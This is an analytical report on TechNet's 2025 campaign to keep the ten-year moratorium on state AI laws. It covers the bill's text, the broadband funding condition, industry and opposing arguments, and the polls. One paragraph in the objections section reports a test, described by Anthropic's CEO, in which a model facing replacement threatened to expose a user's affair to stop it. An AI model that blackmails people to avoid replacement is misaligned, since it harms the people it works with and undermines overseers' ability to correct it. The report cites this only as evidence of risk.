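# TechNet's 2025 campaign to keep the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

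## The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, and who TechNet is

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, publicly urged Congress to keep that provision, usually called the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the bill became law without it three days later.

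The moratorium was a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. When state rules differ, Congress can replace them with a single national rule. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, gives the food labeling standards of 1990 and the trucking rules of 1994 as examples. The moratorium would have displaced state AI laws without a federal AI law to replace them, which Obsolete describes as something Congress had never really done. The closest precedent is probably the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating fares while the federal government was giving up its own control of them, though federal safety rules for aircraft stayed in force.

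### Why it was in a budget bill

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority, so the majority party has a strong incentive to add measures to such a bill that could not pass otherwise.

The Byrd Rule limits this by excluding provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, and those whose budget effect is merely incidental to another policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews the text, and a provision that fails needs 60 votes to stay in.

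The House has no such rule, but Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* that House Republicans still put the moratorium in a spending section. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Neither the money nor the moratorium depended on the other, which left the moratorium very vulnerable once the bill reached the Senate.

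### The House text

The moratorium is section 43201(c) of *H.R. 1* as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it. For ten years from enactment, its main clause would have barred any state or "political subdivision", such as a county or city, from enforcing its own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The commerce condition would have narrowed the ban very little, since nearly all commercial software crosses state lines.

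The ban would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but legislatures could still have passed them. The clause covered "any law or regulation" and had no cut-off date, so it applied to existing laws as well as future ones. Utah, for example, could not have enforced its rule requiring businesses to disclose when a consumer was dealing with generative AI, except for any criminal penalties.

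The ban's scope depended on how the bill defined its terms. The bill used a 2020 statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It defined an AI model as a software component that implements this technology and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. Its definition of an AI system took in software, devices and other tools that rely on AI even "in part", so a product with one small AI feature would count.

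The definition of an automated decision system was even broader because it did not require AI. A program that used only statistics or data analysis was covered if it produced a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that took the place of a person's decision or had a material influence on it. An ordinary statistical formula that produces credit scores would seem to qualify. Senator Maria Cantwell warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo on the later Senate text, that the same term could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

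Then come the exceptions. A state could still enforce a law that met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helps people adopt it.
- It imposes no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and so on), unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems that do a comparable job.
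- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

An "and" joins the conditions, so a law must meet all of them to qualify for the exception. A state privacy statute that treats AI and ordinary software alike, for example, meets the condition on substantive requirements because it is a generally applicable law, meaning one that covers conduct whether or not AI is used. But it fails the purpose condition because it wasn't passed to speed up AI, so the exception does not apply.

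Supporters answered that such a statute never fell under the ban because it does not regulate AI as such. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states would remain free to apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically. "Otherwise regulating" can be read that way, but this reading is hard to square with the rest of the text. If generally applicable laws were never under the ban, the drafters had little reason to mention them in an exception. Courts would have had to decide whether the ban covered these laws.

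A separate exception covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. According to Hendrix and Lima-Strong, the House Rules Committee added this shortly before the floor vote. A spokesperson for the House Energy and Commerce Committee told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The exception did not cover rules enforced only by civil fines. The Rules Committee also rejected an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

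### The Senate's version: a condition on broadband money

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own text on 5 June. It attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to give states money for internet access. BEAD already had $42.45 billion. The committee added $500 million for AI infrastructure and, as Roll Call reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), made a pause in state AI regulation the condition for getting any of it.

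This was meant to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Under the test applied in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a policy demand can survive in a reconciliation bill if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A promise not to enforce AI laws could pass as a term of a grant.

The first draft did not fully match the committee's description. The Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the sentence containing the ban did not mention money. It applied to every "eligible entity", which under BEAD means every state, so a state that turned down the grant would still have been bound. The Center is a progressive think tank and opposed the moratorium, but its reading fits the text. The committee's next draft confined the ban to states that received BEAD money after the bill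 took effect. The committee also called the moratorium a "temporary pause" in that draft, but kept its length at ten years.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, cleared this revised text on Saturday 21 June. *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) called the ruling a surprise. The debate then turned to how much a state would risk by taking a share of the $500 million.

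Cruz's office said that only the new money was at stake. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast, in *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, that the government had already obligated the older funds (legally committed them to the states) and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the condition did not affect them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that it could affect them, because the draft newly allowed the Commerce Department to "deobligate" (take back) any BEAD grant, whatever its date, if the state failed to comply with the moratorium. If a state accepted a few million dollars of the new money, and the department later decided that one of the state's insurance rules regulated automated decision systems, the department could withdraw the state's entire earlier allocation, even if the violation was an honest mistake.

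Bullock and Arnold saw a smaller danger for states that refused the new money. If the department took back an old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and then awarded it again, the grant would carry the moratorium as a condition. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, went further, arguing in a memo that no state could pass its existing funds on to broadband builders without first certifying that it complied with the moratorium. She gave Utah's $317 million as an example. Her claim is less certain, since Bullock and Arnold read the funding condition itself as covering only new money.

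The pressure would have varied by state. By Obsolete's figures, Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's.

MacDonough reopened her review on 26 June and ruled the next day that the provision complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to a Senate Democrats' release that Axios quoted in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Republicans rewrote the text and Cruz declared the issue settled, but Obsolete still read the new wording as putting a state's older allocation at risk once the state took any new money. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), thought the rewrite addressed nearly all of its objections about the older funds but left one ambiguous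 phrase. By then, states that declined the new money appear to have been safe.

Bullock and Arnold had also said that AI companies might be able to go to court themselves to block a state law, as airlines had done under the 1978 act. A state could then have faced a lawsuit even if the Commerce Department chose to be lenient.

In *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the Senate Commerce Committee described the exceptions in more reassuring terms than the House text did. It said the language would preserve traditional consumer protection law and state laws on a person's likeness, and would leave "tech-neutral" laws alone, including those on privacy and child safety online.

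### TechNet

TechNet calls itself a national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives. In a November 2025 brief to the Supreme Court, TechNet (2025) reported more than 100 member companies with over 5 million employees, in fields from AI and cybersecurity to venture capital and finance. Linda Moore, its president and CEO, speaks for it in public statements on the moratorium.

TechNet does ordinary trade association lobbying in Washington. Its staff meet members of Congress and administration officials, write letters, testify at hearings and hold fundraisers. Every spring, it flies in executives from its member companies to meet lawmakers. It also has political action committees that raise money for federal and state candidates.

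The state operation is more unusual. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* describes a team of eight regional executive directors and a deputy, with contract lobbyists in the states that matter most to it. In 2025 the team worked on 808 bills across the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and by TechNet's own count its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. Not all of those bills concerned AI, but the total gives an idea of how much time and staff state legislation requires of an association like this, and how much of both a single federal ban might have saved.

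Several leading AI developers belonged to TechNet. Its announcements show that OpenAI and Scale AI joined, followed later by Anthropic. All three joined before the Canadian developer Cohere, whose arrival Axios reported in *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), so OpenAI and Anthropic were members by October 2024. In June 2025, Obsolete listed OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic as members and said that Microsoft was not one. There is some later support for Google's and Amazon's membership, since TechNet's Executive Council included a senior executive from each in June 2026. Obsolete is the only source here for Meta's membership and Microsoft's absence.

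TechNet membership did not reliably show where a company stood on the moratorium. Google and Meta appear under their own names in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*. Microsoft was not a TechNet member, but Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium. Anthropic was a member while TechNet was campaigning for the moratorium, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the measure in the New York Times.

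## What TechNet asked for and the reasons it gave

Well before Congress considered the moratorium, TechNet wanted federal law to displace state AI laws. In its *Federal AI Policy Framework*, which appears to date from 2023, TechNet asked for consistent national rules to prevent a "patchwork", the supporters' word for AI laws that differ from state to state. It did not ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI in the meantime, and it assumed there would be some state regulation. For example, it wanted federal, state and local authorities to accept each other's AI audits so that startups would not have to pay for the same audit several times.

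### Two requests before the bill

On 31 October 2024, TechNet (2024) wrote to the Democratic and Republican leaders of both chambers of Congress about their last weeks of work that year. It called for "full federal preemption" as part of a national strategy for governing AI. It also asked Congress to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked on testing AI models, a permanent basis in law. This would have strengthened the federal role, but TechNet wanted the institute to concentrate on ways of measuring AI models, a much narrower job than regulating them.

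The next request was much narrower. In a comment dated 11 March on the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing, TechNet (2025) proposed a moratorium "until national standards are adopted" on state legislation specifically about the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. TechNet also wanted the federal approach to leave states some room to deal with high-risk uses of AI that consumers encounter directly, where there was a clear gap and no existing rule applied.

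In its comment, TechNet proposed that companies and the government voluntarily share what they learned about national security threats, and that in return the government agree to federal guardrails that preempted restrictive state rules. TechNet also accepted some narrow federal requirements for the models most likely to pose serious national security risks. But it never defined "national standards" or said whether they had to be binding, so it is unclear what would have ended the pause.

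Google and IBM also asked for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*, which summarized several of the comments on the Action Plan. Of the companies and groups in that summary, only TechNet asked for a moratorium.

### Support for the moratorium in June 2025

On 5 June, the day the Senate Commerce Committee released its version of the moratorium, TechNet published a Morning Consult poll that it had sponsored. The announcement, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (TechNet, 2025), did not mention the moratorium. Moore (2025) linked the poll to the moratorium in an op-ed, which told Congress that it had "an opportunity, and an obligation" to act and presented the moratorium as a way to give lawmakers time to write a national framework.

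On 27 June, the day the parliamentarian ruled on the provision for the second time, TechNet (2025) issued a fact sheet called "Get the Facts". In it, TechNet responded to three criticisms of the moratorium, which it called "the pause": that it would stop states from protecting children online, that it would mainly help the largest technology companies, and that Americans preferred state laws. TechNet said that states could still enforce consumer protection laws, that small companies would benefit most, and that 76 percent of voters supported a single national standard. Three days later, TechNet applauded a compromise that Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had reached on the pause.

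The Senate Commerce Committee listed TechNet among 41 supporters, including groups from outside the technology industry such as the Meat Institute. The list contains only names, so it does not show which draft TechNet had endorsed or whether it had reservations. TechNet was not among the eleven supporters the committee quoted when it publicized the list.

TechNet does not seem to have published a letter to Congress about the moratorium. Its list of releases from 8 May to 30 June shows that it lobbied openly on other subjects (TechNet, 2025). It asked Congress to include gig workers in a tax exemption for tips, led an industry letter on research funding, and wrote to the U.S. Trade Representative about trade talks with the European Union. TechNet also did not sign the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter of 9 June, which supported the moratorium and had many signatories.

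TechNet may well have made the request in private. Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose the subjects they work on. In the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June, TechNet listed "Artificial Intelligence" among the issues its staff had raised with the House, the Senate and the White House. It did not name the budget bill or the moratorium, and under budget matters it listed only technology hubs, science education and workforce training.

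The disclosures by outside firms add little. The Smith-Free Group (2025) reported $30,000 from TechNet for January to March, before the House passed the bill, and mentioned only privacy legislation. Congress.wiki's *Technology Network (aka TechNet)*, which compiles such filings, lists four reports totaling $240,000 and work by another firm, AVOQ. It includes AI among the subjects but does not mention the moratorium. TechNet supported the moratorium so publicly that its lobbyists probably discussed it under the general heading of AI, but none of these filings confirms that.

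### TechNet's case

TechNet began its case with the number of state AI bills. It tracked 69 in 2023 and 473 by the end of October 2024. In March 2025 it put the total for 2024 at nearly 700, and by June Moore cited more than 1,000 for 2025.

TechNet argued that state AI bills differed in scope, in how they defined AI, and in what they required companies to disclose. Many AI companies operate nationally, so they might have to work out for each state whether their products counted as AI and which duties applied. When announcing the poll, Moore went further and called many of the rules "incompatible", which would mean that a single product could not satisfy all of them.

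State laws can also affect people in other states, so California could in effect make AI policy for Montana. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) explained this more fully than TechNet did. Companies want to offer one product nationally, so they will build it to comply with the states that regulate, and people in states that chose not to regulate will get the restricted product too.

This argument is strongest for laws about how companies develop models, because training a frontier model is very expensive and a developer can't realistically train a different one for each state. It is weaker for laws about how companies use AI. If Utah requires a business to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, the business can show the notice only in Utah.

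TechNet next claimed that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies most. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to pay a lawyer to read a statute however many customers it has. Large companies already have legal departments and can spread the cost over more sales. TechNet concluded that a patchwork would protect the big AI developers from competition, and that a pause would help startups compete with them.

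TechNet gave no figure for these costs in its fact sheet, but other supporters did. In a letter of 27 June, U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and six other small-business groups cited an estimate for California's draft rules on automated decisions, made before the state eased them. The estimate was that each business would pay between $21,874 and $32,810 in direct compliance costs in the first year. That is roughly 4 to 7 percent of annual revenue for a business that brings in $500,000, and less than 0.01 percent for one that brings in $500 million.

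The groups added that state-by-state laws would amplify such costs "exponentially", which is an exaggeration. If every state imposed a similar cost, the total would rise in proportion to the number of states, or more slowly if a company could reuse its paperwork. Even so, ten sets of rules as expensive as California's could cost a small firm more than $200,000 in the first year.

TechNet linked these costs to competition with China. It said in October that meeting different states' rules took money that companies could otherwise spend on new products and on competing abroad. In March it had pointed out that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had reached the top of public rankings of open models at the end of 2024. Moore added that American leadership would let the United States set global AI standards. On this view, when a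 state law slows American developers, the harm falls on the whole country, so the state's legislators have little reason to consider it.

TechNet also doubted that states could regulate AI competently, especially where national security was involved. Moore supported this with the poll, in which nearly seven in ten voters agreed that state and local governments lacked the expertise. Voters' opinions are weak evidence of what state officials know. A better reason for federal control over national security matters is probably that the federal government has access to classified information about threats that most state legislators lack.

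Last, TechNet said that Congress needed time to write a national law. Congress can preempt state laws without pausing them first, but TechNet presumably thought that without a pause, companies would spend years adapting to state rules that a federal law would then override, and states would fight harder to keep laws they were already enforcing.

TechNet thought existing laws would protect people in the meantime. It had long argued that these laws prohibit harmful conduct no matter how it is carried out. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the Fair Housing Act, for instance, whether or not software made the choice. If existing laws already cover most of the harm, people lose little by waiting for Congress.

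Different definitions, high compliance costs and competition with China are reasons to have a single national AI law, and they would be just as strong if Congress wrote that law before pausing state laws. Only the need for time supports a pause before a national law exists, and that reason depends on Congress using the time to write one.

### The other trade associations

The other associations made much the same case, but several made more explicit requests. On 24 June the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked the Senate leaders to preserve "the 10-year moratorium on the enforcement" of state and local AI laws. Two days later NVCA (2025), which represents venture capital investors, told Majority Leader John Thune that it strongly supported a ten-year moratorium on all state and local AI regulation. The National Retail Federation, in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published,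 specified that the moratorium should cover "both future and existing" laws.

NetChoice, another technology trade association, was closer to TechNet in tone. When it summarized its letter to the Senate, it described a "temporary pause" that would spare startups from dealing with 50 regulatory frameworks and give the federal government time to develop a national approach.

The Consumer Technology Association also cited a precedent, arguing that Congress used laws such as the Internet Tax Freedom Act in the 1990s to stop states from regulating the internet piecemeal, and that the American internet industry went on to lead the world. Moore similarly said that the internet and telecommunications had both needed federal coordination. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a limited precedent, though, because it restricted certain taxes and left most state regulation of online business alone.

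The Consumer Technology Association was more careful than TechNet about consumer protection. It said states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks if they did so in "technology-neutral ways", meaning through laws that did not single out AI. TechNet said nothing in the pause would prevent states from enforcing or enacting "applicable" consumer protection laws, and gave child safety, data privacy and discrimination as examples. A reader could easily miss that a child safety law written specifically for AI chatbots might not qualify.

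TechNet consistently described the pause as a step toward a national framework. The Chamber of Commerce instead wanted time for Congress to consider regulations and adopt them "as necessary", which could mean adopting none.

### How the bill differed from the March request

In March, TechNet had asked for a pause on state laws about developing frontier models. The moratorium covered nearly all AI, as well as automated decision systems that might not use AI. Both the pause and the moratorium would have covered a state law requiring developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, but only the moratorium would have covered Utah's chatbot disclosure rule or a rule on how insurers use algorithms to set premiums.

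The bill also set a fixed term of ten years, whereas the pause in TechNet's March proposal would have ended when national standards arrived. If Congress and the administration had never agreed on standards, TechNet's pause could have gone on indefinitely. But if standards had arrived after two years, the bill would have kept states from enforcing their laws for another eight, unless Congress changed it.

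The bill was closer in breadth to the "full federal preemption" that TechNet had requested in October 2024. But TechNet had wanted preemption as part of a federal strategy for governing AI, which the bill did not contain.

TechNet's descriptions of the moratorium in June did not reflect these differences. Moore called it a "moratorium on new state-level laws", although it would also have blocked the enforcement of existing ones. The small-business groups made a similar mistake when they called it a moratorium on state "legislation". Moore's fact sheet statement repeats the sentence from the op-ed almost word for word, but refers to a pause on "state-level AI model development laws". That wording is close to the March request and leaves out the many laws about the use of AI that the bill would have covered.

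Neither the op-ed nor the fact sheet gives the length of the pause or mentions the broadband money. Someone who knew of the moratorium only from these two documents would have thought it covered fewer laws than it did, and would not have known that by 27 June a state could avoid it by turning down the new money.

TechNet may still have preferred the narrower version and supported the bill because it was the one on offer. Moore's op-ed gives some support to this reading, since it says a national framework should leave states free to address high-risk consumer uses of AI where regulation has clear gaps. But the moratorium had no exception for AI laws that filled such gaps, so a state that took the money could not have enforced most of them.

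## The objections, and the evidence on the disputed points

Opponents' main objection was to the number of laws the moratorium would affect. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject it. According to Obsolete's summary, they warned that it would nullify state protections against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice), discriminatory rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

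On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* lists them as 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They argued that states respond to new problems faster than Congress does. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* quotes their warning that a ban would "freeze policy innovation" at a time when "experimentation is vital". TechNet treated differences between state laws as a drawback, but the legislators also saw them as a way to find out which rules work.

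On 27 June, the day TechNet issued its fact sheet, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium. They supported the rest of the bill and shared President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but they could not accept a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Venzke (2025) quoted those words to senators on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union. The governors' examples came from Arkansas and Utah, which made it harder to present state AI laws as rules California was imposing on other states.

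Dario Amodei was TechNet's most awkward opponent, because his company, Anthropic, was a member. His op-ed, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes at length, appeared on 5 June, the same day as TechNet's poll. Amodei accepted that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies and weaken the United States against China, but he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on.

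As an example of the risks, Amodei described a test in which Anthropic's newest model had access to a user's emails and learned that it would soon be replaced by a newer one. It threatened to reveal the user's affair to his wife unless he dropped the plan to replace it. Amodei wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks they find. He would let states pass similarly narrow laws in the meantime, which the federal law would then supersede. He and TechNet both wanted a national standard, but they disagreed about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI before it existed.

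Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* answered that an established firm has something to gain from regulation, because regulation reduces competition. The suspicion is fair, since Anthropic said it already published its test results voluntarily and a disclosure law would probably have added little to its burden. But Amodei's motives don't affect whether the moratorium would have left a gap.

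### Could states still protect children and consumers?

TechNet said the pause would not stop states from enforcing "applicable" consumer protection laws, but whether that was true depends on the kind of law.

If a lender's chatbot lied to customers about fees, the state might sue under its general fraud statute. Such a statute, like a general privacy statute, fails the bill's purpose condition. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two supporters of the moratorium, thought general fraud statutes would survive. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025) lists the bill's exceptions as though a law had to meet only one of them. That can't be right, because any law that imposed no fee would then be exempt and the ban would have had almost no effect.

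Their better argument is that courts often presume Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, such as fighting fraud, unless it makes that clear. Lawyers dispute how far this presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. A judge could well have decided that a fraud statute doesn't "regulate" AI at all, so the state would probably have won. The lender would still have had a good reason to raise the point and make the state litigate it.

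The Colorado AI Act of 2024 is a much easier case. The moratorium would have blocked it because the act singles out AI and imposes duties that do not apply to comparable non-AI systems. The act requires companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan also named the act as a likely target in *Policy analysis*.

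Many laws combine general rules with rules about AI, including laws in the areas that TechNet said were safe, such as discrimination. Illinois's general human rights statute would probably have survived the moratorium. But in 2024 the state added provisions that require employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid them to use zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) judged that the moratorium would likely void these additions.

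Cantwell lists 17 states, including Texas, Tennessee and Montana, whose privacy laws let residents opt out of automated profiling. The moratorium would likewise have blocked that right while leaving most of each law in place. Frazier and Thierer largely agreed, writing that a privacy law's general principles would stand but that an "AI-targeted overlay" might not.

They advised states to write neutral laws instead, for example by strengthening anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so a state that followed this advice could still have lost in court. To qualify as generally applicable, its law would also have had to cover comparable systems outside both categories.

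Under the House text, prosecutors could still have enforced a state law that makes it a crime to share AI-generated sexual images of a real person. But the exception covered only the criminal penalty, so a victim might have lost a right to sue under the same law. Cantwell also thought the ban would block a California law that requires social media platforms to let people report sexually explicit deepfakes and to remove those that meet the law's criteria.

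The Senate text of 5 June was worse for prosecutors because it dropped the exception for criminal penalties, as both Haykel and the Center for American Progress found. In a state that accepted the moratorium, prosecutors would have had to argue that a law about AI images was really a general law. TechNet cited only "Budget Reconciliation bill text, June 2025" for its assurance and didn't specify a draft or clause, although the drafts differed.

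Even opponents of the moratorium disagreed about which laws it would block. A New Hampshire law forbids state agencies to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance and discrimination. Cantwell listed it among the laws the moratorium would block, while Haykel thought it would probably survive because it did not concern interstate commerce. The Institute for Law & AI later found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption proposals.

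Some opponents exaggerated how much the moratorium would shield companies. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter of 25 June from more than 100 groups, called it a "total immunity provision" under which a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and not be accountable to anyone. Federal law would still have applied, and general state laws probably would have too.

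The groups had a stronger argument about evidence. A tenant rejected by a screening program because of race can sue under an ordinary housing discrimination law, but only if the tenant finds out that a program made the decision and what it relied on. AI disclosure laws can supply that information. If a state can't enforce them, its general laws still apply but are harder to use.

### Did state laws conflict, and who paid?

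Moore had called many state rules "incompatible". On social media, Obsolete's author asked supporters of the moratorium to name two state rules that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson, who led AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, replied that state bills and laws used 57 definitions of AI, but he did not name two rules that contradicted each other.

Obsolete examined two state laws that seem to conflict. Colorado's AI Act requires companies to keep hiring data to show they did not discriminate, while California's privacy law lets people demand that companies delete their data. A company that hires in both states can obey both laws, because California's allows it to keep data that another legal obligation requires it to keep.

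TechNet named no conflicts between state laws in its fact sheet or op-ed, so it is safer to call the laws "different" than "incompatible". There may still be real conflicts that nobody mentioned, since one exchange on social media can't cover all of state law.

Complying with different state laws can still be expensive. *Obsolete* notes that companies usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, which works when the laws differ only in how much they require. If one state requires records for two years and another for three, a company can keep them all for three. Following the strictest rule doesn't help when laws impose different kinds of duties. Illinois requires employers to notify workers about AI, and California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, so a company subject to both laws has to do both.

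Haykel opposed the moratorium but conceded that preemption would spare startups and small companies high compliance costs. That concession supports TechNet's case better than TechNet's own citation, which reads "cs.CY/Cornell University, January 2023". "cs.CY" is the "Computers and Society" category of a research-paper repository hosted by Cornell. The citation gives no title or author, so a reader can't tell which of that month's papers TechNet meant. No paper from January 2023 could have measured the cost of the Utah and Colorado AI laws, which passed in 2024.

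The number of state bills is also a poor measure of cost. Using a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 by mid-August, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that very few had become law. A company may spend some lawyers' time on a pending bill, but it does not have to comply with it.

Some of the laws that worried the moratorium's supporters would not have affected small companies. Frazier and Thierer warned that reporting and audit requirements in New York's proposed RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill would add up, "especially for smaller labs and startups". But the New York bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A legislature can use a threshold like this to exempt small firms and still regulate large ones.

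A burdensome state law can also be stopped without a moratorium. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the state agreed to pause enforcement, a federal court then blocked enforcement, and legislators advanced a narrower replacement. But a startup usually can't afford such a lawsuit.

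### Did voters want the moratorium?

TechNet's fact sheet also claimed that "the American people want this pause", citing the Morning Consult poll. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives the questions and results. Morning Consult interviewed 2,065 registered voters online on 3 and 4 June, and the margin of error was two percentage points.

The 76 percent figure comes from a question Morning Consult asked twice. Voters had to choose between a single national policy on AI development and "50 individual states mandating their own" policies. They could not choose both or say they didn't know. The first time, 71 percent chose the national policy.

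Morning Consult then gave respondents nine more questions and statements, mostly about the drawbacks of state laws. It asked, for example, how worried they were that a "fragmented system" of laws would make it harder to beat China, and whether they agreed that 50 changing sets of laws would hold back smaller companies. One question mentioned the opposing view that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. When Morning Consult repeated the original choice, 76 percent picked the national policy, and TechNet publicized that number.

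These questions probably had less influence than one might suspect. Support for the national policy grew by 88 people, or about four percentage points, from what was already a large majority. But even the first answer came after a question about China and a statement in favor of a national standard, so the starting point was not completely neutral.

More importantly, Morning Consult never asked about a moratorium or mentioned ten years. It asked voters to choose between a national policy and 50 state policies, and the moratorium would have created neither. In the same poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial for compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Many people who preferred a national policy probably expected states to keep some role.

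Moore also overstated two of the other results. Moore claimed in the op-ed that 69 percent of voters believed state-by-state regulation would "cement the power of big players". Those voters had agreed that keeping up with 50 sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. There was no mention of large companies in that statement. Sixty-eight percent agreed with a separate statement about startups competing with bigger companies, but it was about the benefits of a national standard.

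Moore also wrote that nearly seven in ten voters thought state and local governments lacked the expertise "to regulate AI effectively or identify national security risks". But those voters had agreed that these governments might be unable to spot security vulnerabilities in AI and "should not set national security standards" for it. That statement combines two claims, and someone could agree with it just because national security is a federal job. The result doesn't show whether voters trust their state to regulate chatbots or hiring software.

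Opponents had their own polls. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition against the moratorium and commissioned a survey of 1,022 voters from the polling firm Echelon Insights. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent opposed putting a ten-year preemption of state AI regulation in the budget bill, and that Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31.

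The release paraphrases that question, so its fairness is hard to judge, and the wording the release does quote is at least as slanted as TechNet's. For example, 81 percent agreed that AI's advances are exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Voters who agreed with the first half were under some pressure to accept the second. Perhaps most usefully, the poll found that 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option TechNet's poll did not offer.

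The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and family life, asked voters most directly about the moratorium. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. Asked on 18 June whether they were for or against a federal law that "would block states from regulating AI for ten years", 55 percent of them were opposed, 18 percent were in favor and 27 percent were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 44 percent to 23 percent, with a third unsure.

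This wording also has flaws. "Block" sounds harsh, and the question gave no reason for the moratorium and left out the exceptions and the broadband money. Support would probably have been higher if it had mentioned competition with China. But the question described the measure's central feature accurately and allowed people to say they were unsure, and the 37-point gap is too large to attribute to one word.

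A voter can prefer one national policy to 50 state policies and still oppose blocking state laws when there is no national policy, so the polls do not really contradict each other. On the moratorium itself, the evidence is against TechNet's claim.

### Would a pause have led to a federal law?

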